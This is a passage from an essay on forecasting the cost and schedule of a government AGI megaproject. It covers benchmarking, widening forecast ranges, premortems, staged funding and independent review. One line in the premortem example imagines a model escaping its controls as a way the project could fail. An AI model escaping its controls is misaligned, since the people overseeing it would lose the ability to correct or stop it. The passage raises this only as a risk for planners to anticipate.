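Locatelli's alternative is benchmarking, which means studying how particular features of past projects affected their performance, then looking for those features in a new project. A study of 44 European megaprojects, five of them nuclear, linked success to better engagement with regulators, local people and environmental groups. Benchmarking doesn't produce a probability distribution, but it could help an AGI project avoid the fights over permits and pipelines that have delayed some data centers.

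### Forecasting when no class fits

A forecaster can still use reference classes for the parts of the project that have precedents, such as construction, but the research has no good class. The research forecast should be based on measured trends and expert judgment. The research should also have its own budget line, so that nobody mistakes a precise construction estimate for a precise estimate of the whole project.

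The forecaster should also widen the range to allow for a poor fit. A simple version is:

total spread = √(s² + d²)

The total spread of the forecast is √(s² + d²), where s is the spread of overruns in the borrowed class and d is the forecaster's uncertainty about how far that class's average is from the right average. If s is 80 percentage points, as in the NASA data, and d is 60, the total spread is 100. The range for an AGI project should extend in both directions, because new technology usually makes projects later and more expensive, but AI that speeds up research could make this one finish early. The formula understates the risk of extreme overruns if the distribution has fat tails.

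Planners can look for dangers that don't appear in any reference class by holding a premortem, in which the team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. For the example project, the team might say that a company reached AIR-10 first, a model escaped its controls, or a panel couldn't agree on whether the system passed.

Staged funding makes the project less dependent on the original forecast. Suppose Congress released $100 billion of the $400 billion, with a review before the rest. If the project had a 48% chance of failing and the review caught half of the failures, the review would save an average of $72 billion (0.48 × 0.5 × $300 billion). But if reviewers also mistakenly canceled one in ten of the projects that would have succeeded, the chance of success would fall from 52% to about 47%.

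The first stage should pay for detailed planning as well as experiments. Locatelli cites data from the consultant Edward Merrow showing that industrial megaprojects with poor early planning can be expected to miss their cost estimates by 50% or more. The first stage could also settle the rules of the AIR-10 test, including how much computing each team gets, before anyone has a result to defend.

Reviews should happen on fixed dates, for the same reason that the Microsoft contract was better tied to a date than to a declaration of AGI. The criteria for continuing must also allow for measurement error. A rule that the project continues only if AI has at least doubled the pace of research would be hard to apply when a careful assessment can't distinguish a 1.3-fold speedup from a threefold one. A better rule would use several measures and leave a wide gap between the results that justify continuing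 and those that justify stopping.

Someone other than the project's sponsor should make the decision. People tend to use what they have already spent to justify spending more, which Flyvbjerg calls escalation of commitment. In the study of 219 IT projects, those with an effective sponsor were more likely to have extreme overruns, perhaps because such sponsors continued projects that should have ended.

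Frequent reviews can raise costs if contractors don't know whether they will be paid. Annual funding limits added over a billion dollars to the expected cost of the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress could reduce this problem by committing enough money to finish each data center once work on it begins, while reviewing the research and any new sites separately. If the research failed, the government would at least own completed buildings that it could sell or use for something else.
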